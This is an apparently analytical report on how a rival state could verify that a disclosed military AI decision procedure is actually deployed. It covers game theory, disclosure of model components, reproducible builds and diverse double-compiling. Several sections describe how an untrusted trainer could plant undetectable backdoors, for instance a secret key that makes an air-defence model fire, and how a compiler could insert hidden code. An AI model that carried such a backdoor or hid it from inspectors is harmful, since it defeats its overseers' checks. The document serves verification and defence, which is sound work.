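# Proving that a disclosed military AI decision procedure is the one actually deployed

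## Why does publishing a military AI's decision procedure not make it believable?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to analyse intelligence, recommend targets, support commanders and steer weapons. What such a system does with a given input depends on its decision procedure, which consists of the trained model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the code around them, the prompts and settings, the tools the system can call and the rules for updating it. A state could publish that procedure, or show it privately to a rival, to reassure the rival about how its forces will behave. The rival then needs to know whether the disclosed procedure is the one that runs. Verification of deployed military AI is the attempt to find this out from evidence, even though the inspected state owns the machines and may have good reasons to cheat.

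Suppose State A has an AI-run air-defence network along its border with State B. A discloses the network's policy, which is to hold fire unless two independent sensors, such as a ground radar and an infrared satellite, both report an inbound missile. B likes this rule because its patrols and airliners fly near the border, and a network that fired on one faulty radar return could start a war that neither government wants. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, notes that nuclear deterrence led to mistaken near-launches over things as ordinary as odd weather. If B believed that A's network followed the two-sensor rule, it could keep its own missiles off alert. B's engineers have read A's code and found the rule in it, but they don't know whether A's batteries run that code.

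### Why a state would want a rival to read its code

States have trouble believing each other's promises. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) draws on the political scientist James Fearon for two reasons why rational states may fight wars that leave both worse off: they cannot credibly commit to a peaceful alternative, and they have incentives to misrepresent what they privately know, such as their military strength. Even without war, states that distrust each other spend money on arms races, surveillance and forces on standby.

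Disclosing a military AI's decision procedure looks like a way to make commitments believable, because a rival can study a program, test it and sometimes prove things about it, which it cannot do with a general's intentions. Disclosure can serve threats as well as restraint, since an automatic response deters an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a control system that sensor input alone could trigger, so as to guarantee nuclear retaliation, but *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that Moscow seems to have told outsiders little about it.

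Disclosure can also reveal a state's weaknesses. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, two countries dispute territory, and one of them knows both the strength of its army and the location of its weak point. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also learn the weak point. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, and then fight a war that proof of its strength could have averted. State A has a similar problem, because B's pilots could stay below the sensor thresholds in A's policy if they knew them. A will therefore want to disclose as little as possible, which will leave B wondering about the rest.

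### Programs that read each other

The best theoretical case for disclosure comes from a branch of game theory that studies players who act through programs. Its standard example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
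|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating could mean that state A runs the two-sensor rule and state B keeps its missiles off alert. A scores higher by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. The payoffs are usually labeled T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0).

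In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program that receives the other's source code before it moves. Consider a program that cooperates if the other code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither gains by deviating, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. It sustains cooperation even though the game is played only once and no court enforces agreements.

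Exact matching fails if one of the files has a stray space. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies less fragile programs. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all proofs up to a set length for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies cooperate if their search limit is long enough, and no opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it never cooperates without a valid proof.

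All of this assumes that the code a program reads is the code it faces. Critch and colleagues build this into their definition of a game's outcome, which gives each program the other's source and stipulates that this source is "a valid copy of the agent's source code". That stipulation is harmless in a theorem, but for A and B the entire difficulty is establishing that it holds. DUPOC's protection also fails if A can swap programs, because a proof about the file A published doesn't apply to a different program that controls the interceptors.

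### When the disclosed program may not be in charge

Suppose A has disclosed Tennenholtz's program, and B assigns probability q to A actually running it and probability 1 − q to A running something else that defects. Suppose also, for now, that A's program reads the code B actually runs.

If B submits the matching program, it gets R when the disclosure is genuine and S when it is not:

qR + (1 − q)S = 3q

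If B submits a program that defects, it gets P in either case. A's disclosed program would notice the mismatch and defect, and the hidden one defects anyway. Cooperation therefore pays only while 3q is greater than 1, that is, while q is above one third. In general the threshold is

q* = (P − S) / (R − S)

The threshold is as low as one third only because, with these numbers, misplaced trust leaves B just one point worse off than mutual defection. If S is −100 instead, because B stood its missiles down and then lost its aircraft to a network with no two-sensor rule, the threshold rises to 101/103, or about 98%. How much certainty a rival should demand therefore depends on how much it would lose if its trust were misplaced.

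Publication by itself does very little to raise q, because an honest A and a cheating A would publish the same files. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) provide a model that makes this precise in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code, and a "transparency map" determines which belief goes with which actual program. If the map identifies the opponent's program exactly, the results above hold. If it gives the same belief whatever the opponent submitted, the players face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Unchecked publication is the second case, since B sees the same file whatever A runs. Between these extremes, they found in their experiments that more transparency increased the amount of cooperation an equilibrium could sustain.

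A also has an incentive to swap its program. If B cooperates, A gets 3 if it is honest and 5 if it has swapped. If B has a probability d of catching the swap in time to respond by defecting, the swap is worth 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d, and it stops being attractive once d exceeds one half (in general, (T − R)/(T − P)). When d is zero, a self-interested A always swaps, and B, who can work this out, has no reason to hold a q much above zero. A must also be able to check B's program, because if B could swap unseen, it would do better by defecting at every value of q.

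Publication alone has some value, because engineers leak, allies compare notes, and a government caught lying is in a weaker position at the next negotiation. A long record of honest disclosure should therefore count for something. But *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that when stakes rise over time, most parties do best by being honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do when the stakes are high. This makes an honest record weaker evidence of what they will do later. Air defence fits this description fairly well, since the attack that matters most may come only once.

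### The chain of claims

The statement "the disclosed procedure is in charge" combines several claims, and cheating requires only one of them to be false. For A's air-defence network, there are six such claims.

1. **The disclosed files are complete.** They contain everything that fixes the network's behaviour. A might have left out a settings file under which one sensor is enough during a crisis. (With a trained model, completeness is a harder matter than it sounds.)
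2. **These files yield this build.** Batteries run a compiled program, which engineers produce from the source code and package with the weights. A might have compiled it from other source, or with a compiler that inserts something extra.
3. **The batteries have loaded this build.** A might keep the genuine one on a demonstration machine.
4. **This build produced these outputs.** When A shows B a log of last year's alarms, each with the decision to hold fire, those decisions came from the disclosed program and A did not write them in afterwards.
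5. **The inputs and settings are as A declared them.** The code asks for two independent sensors. If technicians feed one radar into both channels, the code runs exactly as published and the rule means nothing.
6. **Nothing else commands the interceptors.** There is no second computer, hidden radio link or undeclared console that can launch them. This property goes by the name of sole control.

In the previous calculation, q is the probability that all six links hold. If B were 95% sure of each link, given that the earlier ones hold, q would be about 74%. That is well above the threshold of one third but far below 98%, which would require B to be about 99.7% sure of each.

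In verification terms, A is the prover, the party that makes a claim about its AI, and B is the verifier, the party that checks it. Arms control texts call them the host and the inspector. What B can learn depends heavily on what A can fake. The cautious assumption is that A is a state-level adversary, a government with physical possession of the machines, influence over their suppliers, first-rate cyber capability and years to prepare. Such a government can order its chip designers to help and forbid them to talk about it. Most commercial security tools are designed to counter weaker adversaries, such as a criminal on the network or a dishonest employee at a data centre.

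### What basic cryptography can bind

Three cryptographic tools come up at nearly every link.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and no one has published a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. To check whether they hold the same model weights, A and B can compare 64 characters instead of hundreds of gigabytes.

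A valid **digital signature** shows that the holder of a private key signed a particular message and that nobody has altered the message since. A keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A uses the private key to compute a signature for the message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

A **cryptographic commitment** binds a party to data it has not yet revealed. A adds a long random number to its secret policy and publishes the hash of the result. B learns nothing useful from the hash, because the random number stops B from hashing likely policies until one matches. After an incident, A reveals the policy and the number, and B recomputes the hash. If it matches the published hash, A did not rewrite the policy after the incident.

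These tools are very strong, but they bind only files and statements. A can hash the two-sensor policy, sign and publish the hash, and then load something else onto the batteries. Every mathematical check would still succeed. Governments have signed false statements before, and A's signature proves only that A made the statement.

### Authentic, good, and kept

People who argue about disclosed military AI often conflate three questions: whether the procedure is authentic (meaning it is the one that commands the forces), whether it is a good procedure, and whether the state will keep its pledge to follow it.

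Any combination of answers is possible. A's two-sensor rule might be authentic but bad, if it waits so long for the satellite that real missiles get through, or if B can fool both sensors with the same decoy. It might also be authentic and good until A's president, facing a war, orders the engineers to remove it. Weapons testers and lawyers can judge the rule's quality if they have the files. Whether a pledge will survive a crisis depends on interests and politics, so inspecting a computer cannot settle it. Proving deployment establishes only authenticity. B would ultimately like to know more, but without that proof it cannot tell whether the other two answers apply to the deployed system or only to a published document.

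### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States and China now discuss military AI at the highest level, but they have not yet discussed verification. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the White House, they set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither includes any means of enforcement or verification. She classes both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, meaning that they are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other.

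The agenda has since widened a little. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said ahead of the next summit that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Even for the incident channel, public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

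Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne/Reuters, 2026). Bessent also mentioned unspecified "other safeguards", but the report describes no way for either side to check. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

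Multilateral talks are at an earlier stage. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. No such rules exist yet, so a rival cannot check whether a state is following them.

None of these arrangements, as made public, gives one government the right to examine another's deployed code. The Shenzhen understanding would need such a right fairly soon if either side took it seriously. "A human is involved" is partly a claim about software: that the program waits for an officer's approval before it passes on a launch order, that the machines run the version with this step, and that no other route to the launchers bypasses that step.

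## What has to be disclosed when the decision procedure is a trained model?

Completeness, the first link in the chain of claims, is a modest demand for a rule-based system. A's two-sensor rule fits on one line:

`permit_launch = radar_confirms and infrared_confirms`

B's engineers can read the line, check the four combinations of its two inputs and see that only one permits a launch. Because the text is the procedure, an exception for crises would have to be written into it, and a patient reader would find it.

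Suppose A now replaces the rule with a trained model that takes in radar tracks, infrared images, flight plans and intelligence reports, and returns probabilities for "fire" and "hold". A's engineers trained it on recorded and simulated incidents until it held fire whenever only one sensor reported a missile. B receives a file of perhaps billions of numbers, and no line in it states the two-sensor rule. If the model has learned the rule, the rule exists only as a pattern in the outputs B can get by running the model on different inputs.

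### More than the weights

The weights are only one of the parts that determine what such a system does. For each part, the table gives an example of how A could mislead B by leaving it out, even if every file B received were genuine.

| Part | What it fixes | What A could hide by omitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the model's layers connect | The deployed version has no connection from the infrared input to the output |
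| Weights | What the model learned in training | A later round of training made the model quicker to fire |
| Numerical precision | How finely the computer rounds each number | Rounding on the batteries' small chips pushes a borderline track over the firing threshold |
| Inference code | How the hardware runs the model | The code drops some infrared frames before they reach the model |
| Sampling settings | How the program picks an action from the model's probabilities | The program picks at random in proportion, so a 2% probability of "fire" means one launch in 50 alarms |
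| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before every input | "At alert level 2, one sensor is enough" |
| Retrieved data | Files that the system looks up as it runs | The list of civil air corridors lacks one that B's airliners use |
| Memory | What the system carries over from earlier events | A note from last month marks the infrared satellite as unreliable |
| Tools | Other programs that the model can call | The "second sensor" tool queries the first radar again |
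| Surrounding software | How an output becomes an order | "Recommend fire" turns into a launch after ten seconds without an objection |
| Update and override rules | Who may change or overrule the system | A regional commander can load a different model overnight |

A system's behaviour can change by accident through several of these parts, even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such cases in the company's AI coding assistant in March and April 2026. Engineers lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before answering. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. A new line in the system prompt capped the length of its replies, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and its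 engineers needed more than a week to trace the bug, although they had full access and wanted to find it.

Inference code can have the same effect. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a server misconfiguration corrupted some outputs from Anthropic's models in August 2025, and a latent compiler bug affected another model for almost two weeks. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, recalls Anthropic's assurance that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Anyone relying on that number would have missed the 56.5 hours in which a botched upgrade of the inference software degraded Claude Opus 4.1.

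Numerical precision matters most near a threshold, which is also where a decision to fire is hardest. When the organisers of an annual contest for tools that prove properties of neural networks checked the tools' answers, they found that borderline cases can change classification depending on the numerical details of how a computer runs the network (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They fixed the software versions and the platform to make results repeatable, but they acknowledge that the verdicts still depend on the implementation. B therefore needs to know A's numerical precision and inference software as well as A's weights.

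If a model uses tools, part of the decision procedure can run outside the battery. For example, if A's model queries a server at headquarters before it answers, B can have every file on the battery and still not know what the server will return. The disclosure has to include the server's program and data, or the system has to work without the server.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) list model weights, code, training data and logs as examples of components that states could share for inspection. They want privacy-preserving agreements to settle which components inspectors see, and checks by several parties to replace today's self-verification.

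The list is sensible but too short. "Code" could be read to include the inference program and the software around it, but prompts, settings, retrieved files and memory should be listed separately, because a state could withhold them by arguing that they are not code. Training data and logs are useful additions because they can show B which situations the model was trained on and what it did in service. Both are also very sensitive. A's training data, for example, would probably include recordings of B's aircraft, which would reveal what A's sensors can detect.

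Fujimoto and Benz also hold that human oversight remains critical until states agree on formal definitions of prohibited capabilities. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. Whether A's officers could do what Petrov did depends on the last row of the table, so B has good reason to ask for the information in that row in writing.

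### What B can do with the exact weights

If A hands over everything in the table, B can run the model on its own computers against any scenario, such as an airliner with a broken transponder or a radar fault during a storm. B can look inside the model as it runs and switch parts off to see what changes. B can also red-team the model, which means searching for inputs that make it misbehave. Having the weights makes that search far more efficient, because B can calculate which small change to an input most raises the probability of "fire", make that change and repeat.

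This is much more than B could learn from watching A's batteries, but it doesn't let B predict every case. If the model wrongly fires in a fraction p of scenarios, the chance that N random tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/N. After a million clean tests, B can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model wrongly fires in fewer than about three scenarios per million. This bound holds only for scenarios like the ones B tested, and a real crisis may not resemble them.

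B cares about the rare cases. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models, now old, played national decision-makers in simulated conflicts. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

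Random testing is even weaker against a deliberate trigger. If one particular 64-bit pattern hidden in the radar data makes the model fire, B could need up to 585 years to find it, even when trying a billion patterns a second.

This access puts A at risk. The search that finds inputs that wrongly cause a launch can also find inputs that wrongly prevent one, and B's air force could exploit those.

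### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

In some cases, B could not find a deliberate trigger even by studying the weights instead of guessing inputs, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a model together with a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly alter any input so that the model gives a different answer of the trainer's choosing. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

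"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two kinds of backdoor. The first works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a routine that checks whether inconspicuous details of an input encode a valid signature, and changes the output if they do. Without the private key, someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee doesn't cover someone who has the weights.

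No efficient algorithm can detect the other kind of backdoor, even when the inspector sees the finished model, the training data and the random numbers that started the training. This holds for a narrower class of models: random Fourier features and simple networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs are conditional. For random Fourier features, they assume that certain lattice problems are hard, from the same family that underlies much post-quantum cryptography. For the simple networks, they assume that it is hard to find a faint hidden structure in random data (a problem known as sparse PCA).

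B therefore cannot treat authentic weights as evidence that the model is harmless. A could disclose every file, run exactly those files on its batteries, and keep the backdoor key secret. To launch against an airliner, A would use the key to adjust the sensor feed by an amount that might pass for noise, and the published model would fire. The trainer in arms control is untrusted by definition, and Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that with a classifier from such a trainer, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed".

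The theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer, which nobody would use for modern air defence. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks that meet certain conditions, mainly that the first layer is a fixed random matrix compressing n input values into m. Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector trying to detect a backdoor in these networks has an advantage over guessing of at most about √(m/n), leaving out logarithmic factors. Compressing a million values into a hundred would make that 1%. The backdoor's key lets its holder build pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, so something that looks nothing like a missile could get the same response as a missile.

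The results for language models are less settled. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier extension that covers some of them, but it relies on a cryptographic tool that is far from practical, and even honestly trained models must contain scrambled circuits. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in B's favour for backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. If a training procedure can teach the model the trigger condition, a defender can use the same procedure to learn that condition. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct it, and experiments on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters supported this.

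That should reassure A, which may worry about a contractor poisoning its data, but it helps B less. Besides the labels, A controls the random numbers and the weights, which Kaneko's proof explicitly leaves out. B would also need examples of the trigger, which A has no reason to supply.

B could try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider having the trainer prove that it ran the training correctly, with random numbers that the verifier supplies or that both sides generate together. This would stop the trainer from hiding a backdoor through its choice of random numbers, as in their second construction. But it adds considerably to the trainer's work, and it doesn't rule out a backdoor if the trainer also chooses the training method. A little further training doesn't reliably help either, because their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

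*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that query the suspect model at random points and combine the answers, so that the output no longer depends on the one input the attacker prepared. The guarantees hold only when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical form, such as one close to a linear function, which is probably not the case for telling a missile from an airliner in clutter.

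### How far interpretability and formal proof had come

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model by working out what its internal parts compute. If it worked completely, B could translate A's weights back into something like rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, finds that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. It also warns about reports that no "deception circuit" was found. If the analysis covered 30% of a model's computations, the circuit may be in the other 70%.

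Even small models are hard to explain fully. Barez and colleagues cite networks trained on a textbook algebra exercise. One team published an explanation of them in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. These networks did not come from a government trying to hide something, which could make the task harder. The survey recommends that analysts state how much of the model they examined and combine interpretability with other tests. B should value any suspicious finding but treat the lack of one as only weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

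Formal verification has the more ambitious aim of proving that a network's output stays within set bounds for every input in a given range. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks that indicate its scale. A network for avoiding aircraft collisions had about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had at most 76,000 parameters after their designers shrank them for verification. The largest network had 138 million parameters. The properties to be proved were narrow, such as whether an image keeps its label when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

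A year later, Ladner and colleagues still called neural network verification an open problem. For large language models, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that the available guarantees cover wrappers around the model, distributions of prompts, tests or records of its actions, but not the model's own worst-case behaviour.

A can therefore choose to have a small network with a few inputs make the firing decision, instead of a giant model. B could then ask for a proof that "fire" is never the network's highest-scoring output when the infrared input indicates that nothing is there. Existing tools can handle questions of roughly this form and size.

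### The full model, a gate or a list of properties

A has broadly three disclosure options. The first is to hand over the full model, which lets B run every test described above and, at later links, compare the deployed system with the disclosed one. But it also gives B the best possible guide to defeating A's air defence, and B still gets no guarantee about how the model behaves on untested inputs. Few governments would accept that trade for a system they expect to use in combat.

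A second option is to keep the model secret and disclose a short rule-based gate that stands between it and the interceptors:

`launch = model_recommends and radar_confirms and infrared_confirms and officer_approves`

Only one of the sixteen combinations of the four inputs leads to a launch. If the infrared sensor has not confirmed a missile, no model output can cause one. This holds for any model, including one with a backdoor that nobody can detect, which makes the gate attractive. *Vertex-Softmax* mentions several runtime monitors that already enforce explicit rules on the actions of language-model systems.

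A real gate would be longer, since it has to check that both sensors are tracking the same object and decide what to do when a signal drops out. It could still be short enough for a complete proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the frontier AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and that nobody needs to trust them because a small checking program rejects any wrong proof. B could accept a proof written by A's own AI after rerunning the checker itself. It would be harder for B and A to agree beforehand on what the proof should show.

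The gate depends on what confirms a target, such as whatever decides that an infrared image shows a missile. If A's secret model makes that decision, the confirmation isn't independent and the gate proves nothing. The detectors that feed the gate must therefore be simple and disclosed too, which reveals something about their thresholds to B's pilots. The gate also covers only restraint, so B learns that the network will not fire without confirmation from two sensors, but not which targets it prefers once both have confirmed. The proof does not establish sole control either.

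The third option is to disclose only properties of the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying that models and their outputs came about as a state claims from verifying that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. A might let B choose 10,000 scenarios, run them on the secret model under conditions both sides accept, and release only the number of launches with a single sensor. B could check that number and nothing else about the model. B would still need proof that the tested model is the deployed one, and a published hash is a start. Baker and colleagues add that meeting a technical rule does not necessarily achieve the policy aim behind it, and a clean score on 10,000 scenarios is a good example.

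For a pledge of restraint like A's, the gate looks like the best option. It gives B the strongest guarantee on the point that matters most to B, and A might agree to reveal the secrets it requires. A pledge that depends on judgement, such as avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians, can't be reduced to a few yes-or-no inputs, so B has to fall back on tests.

### Disclosures that expire

All of this assumes that the procedure stays fixed, but software rarely does for long. Anthropic's account of its coding assistant mentions version 2.1.101 on April 10 and version 2.1.116 on April 20, and Anthropic added and removed the troublesome line in the system prompt within four days. A would also have reason to change its military system quickly, because B will keep inventing decoys that A has to patch against.

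If A issues a new version every p days and B needs r days to examine each one, B has finished examining the version in use for only a fraction (p − r)/p of the time. With weekly updates and a five-day review, that is two days in seven. If the review takes a week or more, B never finishes before A replaces the version under review. Checking only the changes between versions would be quicker, but a small change in a prompt can have a large effect, and retraining can alter every weight.

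A model that keeps learning in service is even harder to disclose, because it has no fixed version and its weights change with the data its sensors collect. A would have to disclose the starting weights, the learning algorithm with its random numbers, and all the data the model learned from, in order. Alternatively, A could freeze the weights at intervals and treat each snapshot as a release.

A could promise to show B each update before loading it. That might work in peacetime, if the waiting period were long enough for B to review the update. In a war, A would not leave a known flaw in its air defence unpatched for a week so that B could read the patch, and B would be foolish to count on it. The gate handles updates better, because A can retrain the model behind it every night without changing the disclosed code. A would then pledge to change the gate itself only after giving notice, and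 B would need to check one short program that stays the same for years.

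## How can a rival tie the disclosed code and weights to one exact build?

Suppose A discloses the source code of the gate and its detectors and keeps the large model secret. B's engineers have read the source, but the batteries run a version compiled into machine code, the instructions a processor executes. Machine code is so hard to read that B can't check a large program by reading it, so B needs other evidence that the build came from the source its engineers read.

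B could compile the same source itself and compare the two hashes, which match if the files are identical. But two builds of the same source often differ even when no one has tampered with them.

### Where differences enter

| Step | How an honest build can vary | What A could slip in |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the source | The released archive contains files that the project's repository lacks | A file that B never reviewed |
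| Fetching dependencies | A maths library has had an update since last week | A library that reports a confirmation when a sensor is silent |
| Compiling | A newer compiler arranges the instructions differently | A compiler that drops the infrared check |
| Using the build machine | The clock, time zone or folder names end up in the file | A server that swaps one source file for another |
| Packaging | The archive stores its files in a different order | An extra settings file |

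In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the Linux distribution Debian, Levsen (2026) lists timestamps first among the common causes of mismatched builds, then folder names on the build machine, then "all the rest", which he says might include backdoors. Dependencies can also change between builds. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that works to remove such differences, describes a developer whose rebuild of the search tool grep didn't match, although another rebuilder's had. The grep build downloads translations from a remote site, where they can change.

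Even finding the right source code for a release can be difficult. The usual method is to use the version label to match the release to a point in the project's history. This failed for 15% of the 2,984 Python packages studied by Li, Jiang and colleagues, according to the July 2026 Reproducible Builds report.

Harmless differences are a problem for B because A can hide a deliberate change among them. If a rebuilt file differs from A's in ten thousand places, B has to explain every difference correctly, since a single mistake could let a deliberate change go unnoticed.

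### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the output bit for bit. Engineers remove sources of variation by replacing the current time with a fixed date, identifying each dependency by its hash, and recording the exact versions of the compiler and libraries. B can then rebuild A's gate on its own computers and compare the hash of the result with the hash of A's build.

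Other parties can also do the rebuild. A neutral state's rebuild would add little to B's confidence, since B trusts its own, but it would protect A if B falsely announced a mismatch.

Debian shows that this can be done in a large project. Independent servers take the packages that Debian distributes, recreate the recorded build environment, rebuild each package and compare the files. This is a stricter test than building a package twice in a laboratory and comparing the results because, as Reproducible Builds points out, only rebuilding the distributed files can reveal a compromised official build system. B should likewise insist on rebuilding the file that A installs, not a demonstration version.

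According to Levsen, on May 9, 2026 the servers could reproduce 97.2% of the packages in Debian's next release for standard PC processors, compared with 95.6% for the previous release. 512 source packages failed. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that month that the project would block new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible, though exceptions are still possible. Levsen calls reaching 100% a political rather than a technical decision. For a short gate with few dependencies, A and B could reasonably insist on 100%.

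The software around AI models is harder to reproduce exactly. Much of it is in Python, and *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) examined rebuilds of 12,180 popular Python releases. Only 15.4% of the rebuilds from one tool, and 19.1% from another, were identical to the published files. Among rebuilds whose source matched, the paper's own program, which ignores differences it can show to be harmless, accepted 60.2% and 78.9% respectively as equivalent. This looser test is useful to a company looking for malware, but B should be more reluctant to accept it, because A could study the permitted differences and try to hide a change inside one.

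A build can also stop being reproducible over time. Reproducible Builds reports that Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once passed the test. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% passed again. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures to build. B may want to re-examine a build years later, after an incident, so it should store every input, including the compiler, on the day of disclosure.

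If A refuses to hand over some of the source, it can instead offer a provenance record, a signed statement of which source, tools and dependencies went into a build. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that companies commonly have a trusted outside service, such as GitHub's, do the build and sign the record. But A is unlikely to send air-defence code to a foreign company, and if A's own server signs the record, B has only A's word for it. The Kettle system (Arko and Asad, 2026) runs the build inside a trusted execution environment, so the hardware attests to the record while the source stays secret, but B then has to trust hardware that A owns.

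### A compiler that inserts what no source shows

Even when the hashes match, B has repeated the build with a compiler that someone also had to compile. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how to exploit this dependence and credited the idea to a US Air Force security review.

Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, first changed a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change. So he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He could then compile this version once and delete both changes from the source. The source would be clean, but any compiler that the corrupted binary built from it would still be corrupted. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny"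 protects against untrusted code.

A could target the gate with a compiler that detects the line with the two-sensor rule and produces machine code that checks only the radar. If B repeats the build with a copy of A's compiler, B gets the same one-sensor program and the hashes match. If B uses a different compiler, the hashes won't match even if A is honest, because two compilers almost never turn the same source into the same machine code.

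Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way around this, building on a short 1998 post by Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, A's compiler is a binary, C, and A says it produced C by having the compiler compile its own source, S. B also has an unrelated compiler, T.

1. B compiles S with T, which gives a new compiler, X. Its machine code differs from C's, because T made it. But if T is honest, X does what S specifies.
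2. B compiles S again, this time with X, which gives Y.
3. B compares Y with C, bit for bit.

If C has not been tampered with, it also does what S specifies, so C and X should turn the same source into the same machine code, even though they are different files. Y should therefore be identical to C. If C contains Thompson's trick, Y lacks it, so Y and C differ. When A built C with an older version of the compiler, B starts from that version's source instead.

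Wheeler proved that a match shows that the binary corresponds to its source, provided that T has no hidden code that affects this test and handles every language feature S uses, and that B's computers and comparison tool are trustworthy. An honest compiler must be deterministic to pass, giving the same output whenever it gets the same input.

The method detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. Wheeler also tried it on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as T, and at first the files did not match. After a long search, Wheeler found that GCC's build scripts copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. Once this was corrected, the files were identical. A mismatch therefore warrants investigation but does not prove cheating.

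B has an unusual advantage here, even over a state-level adversary, because A doesn't know which compiler B will use as T and would have to plant the same trick in every candidate. B could even write its own compiler and keep it secret, and it wouldn't matter if that compiler were slow.

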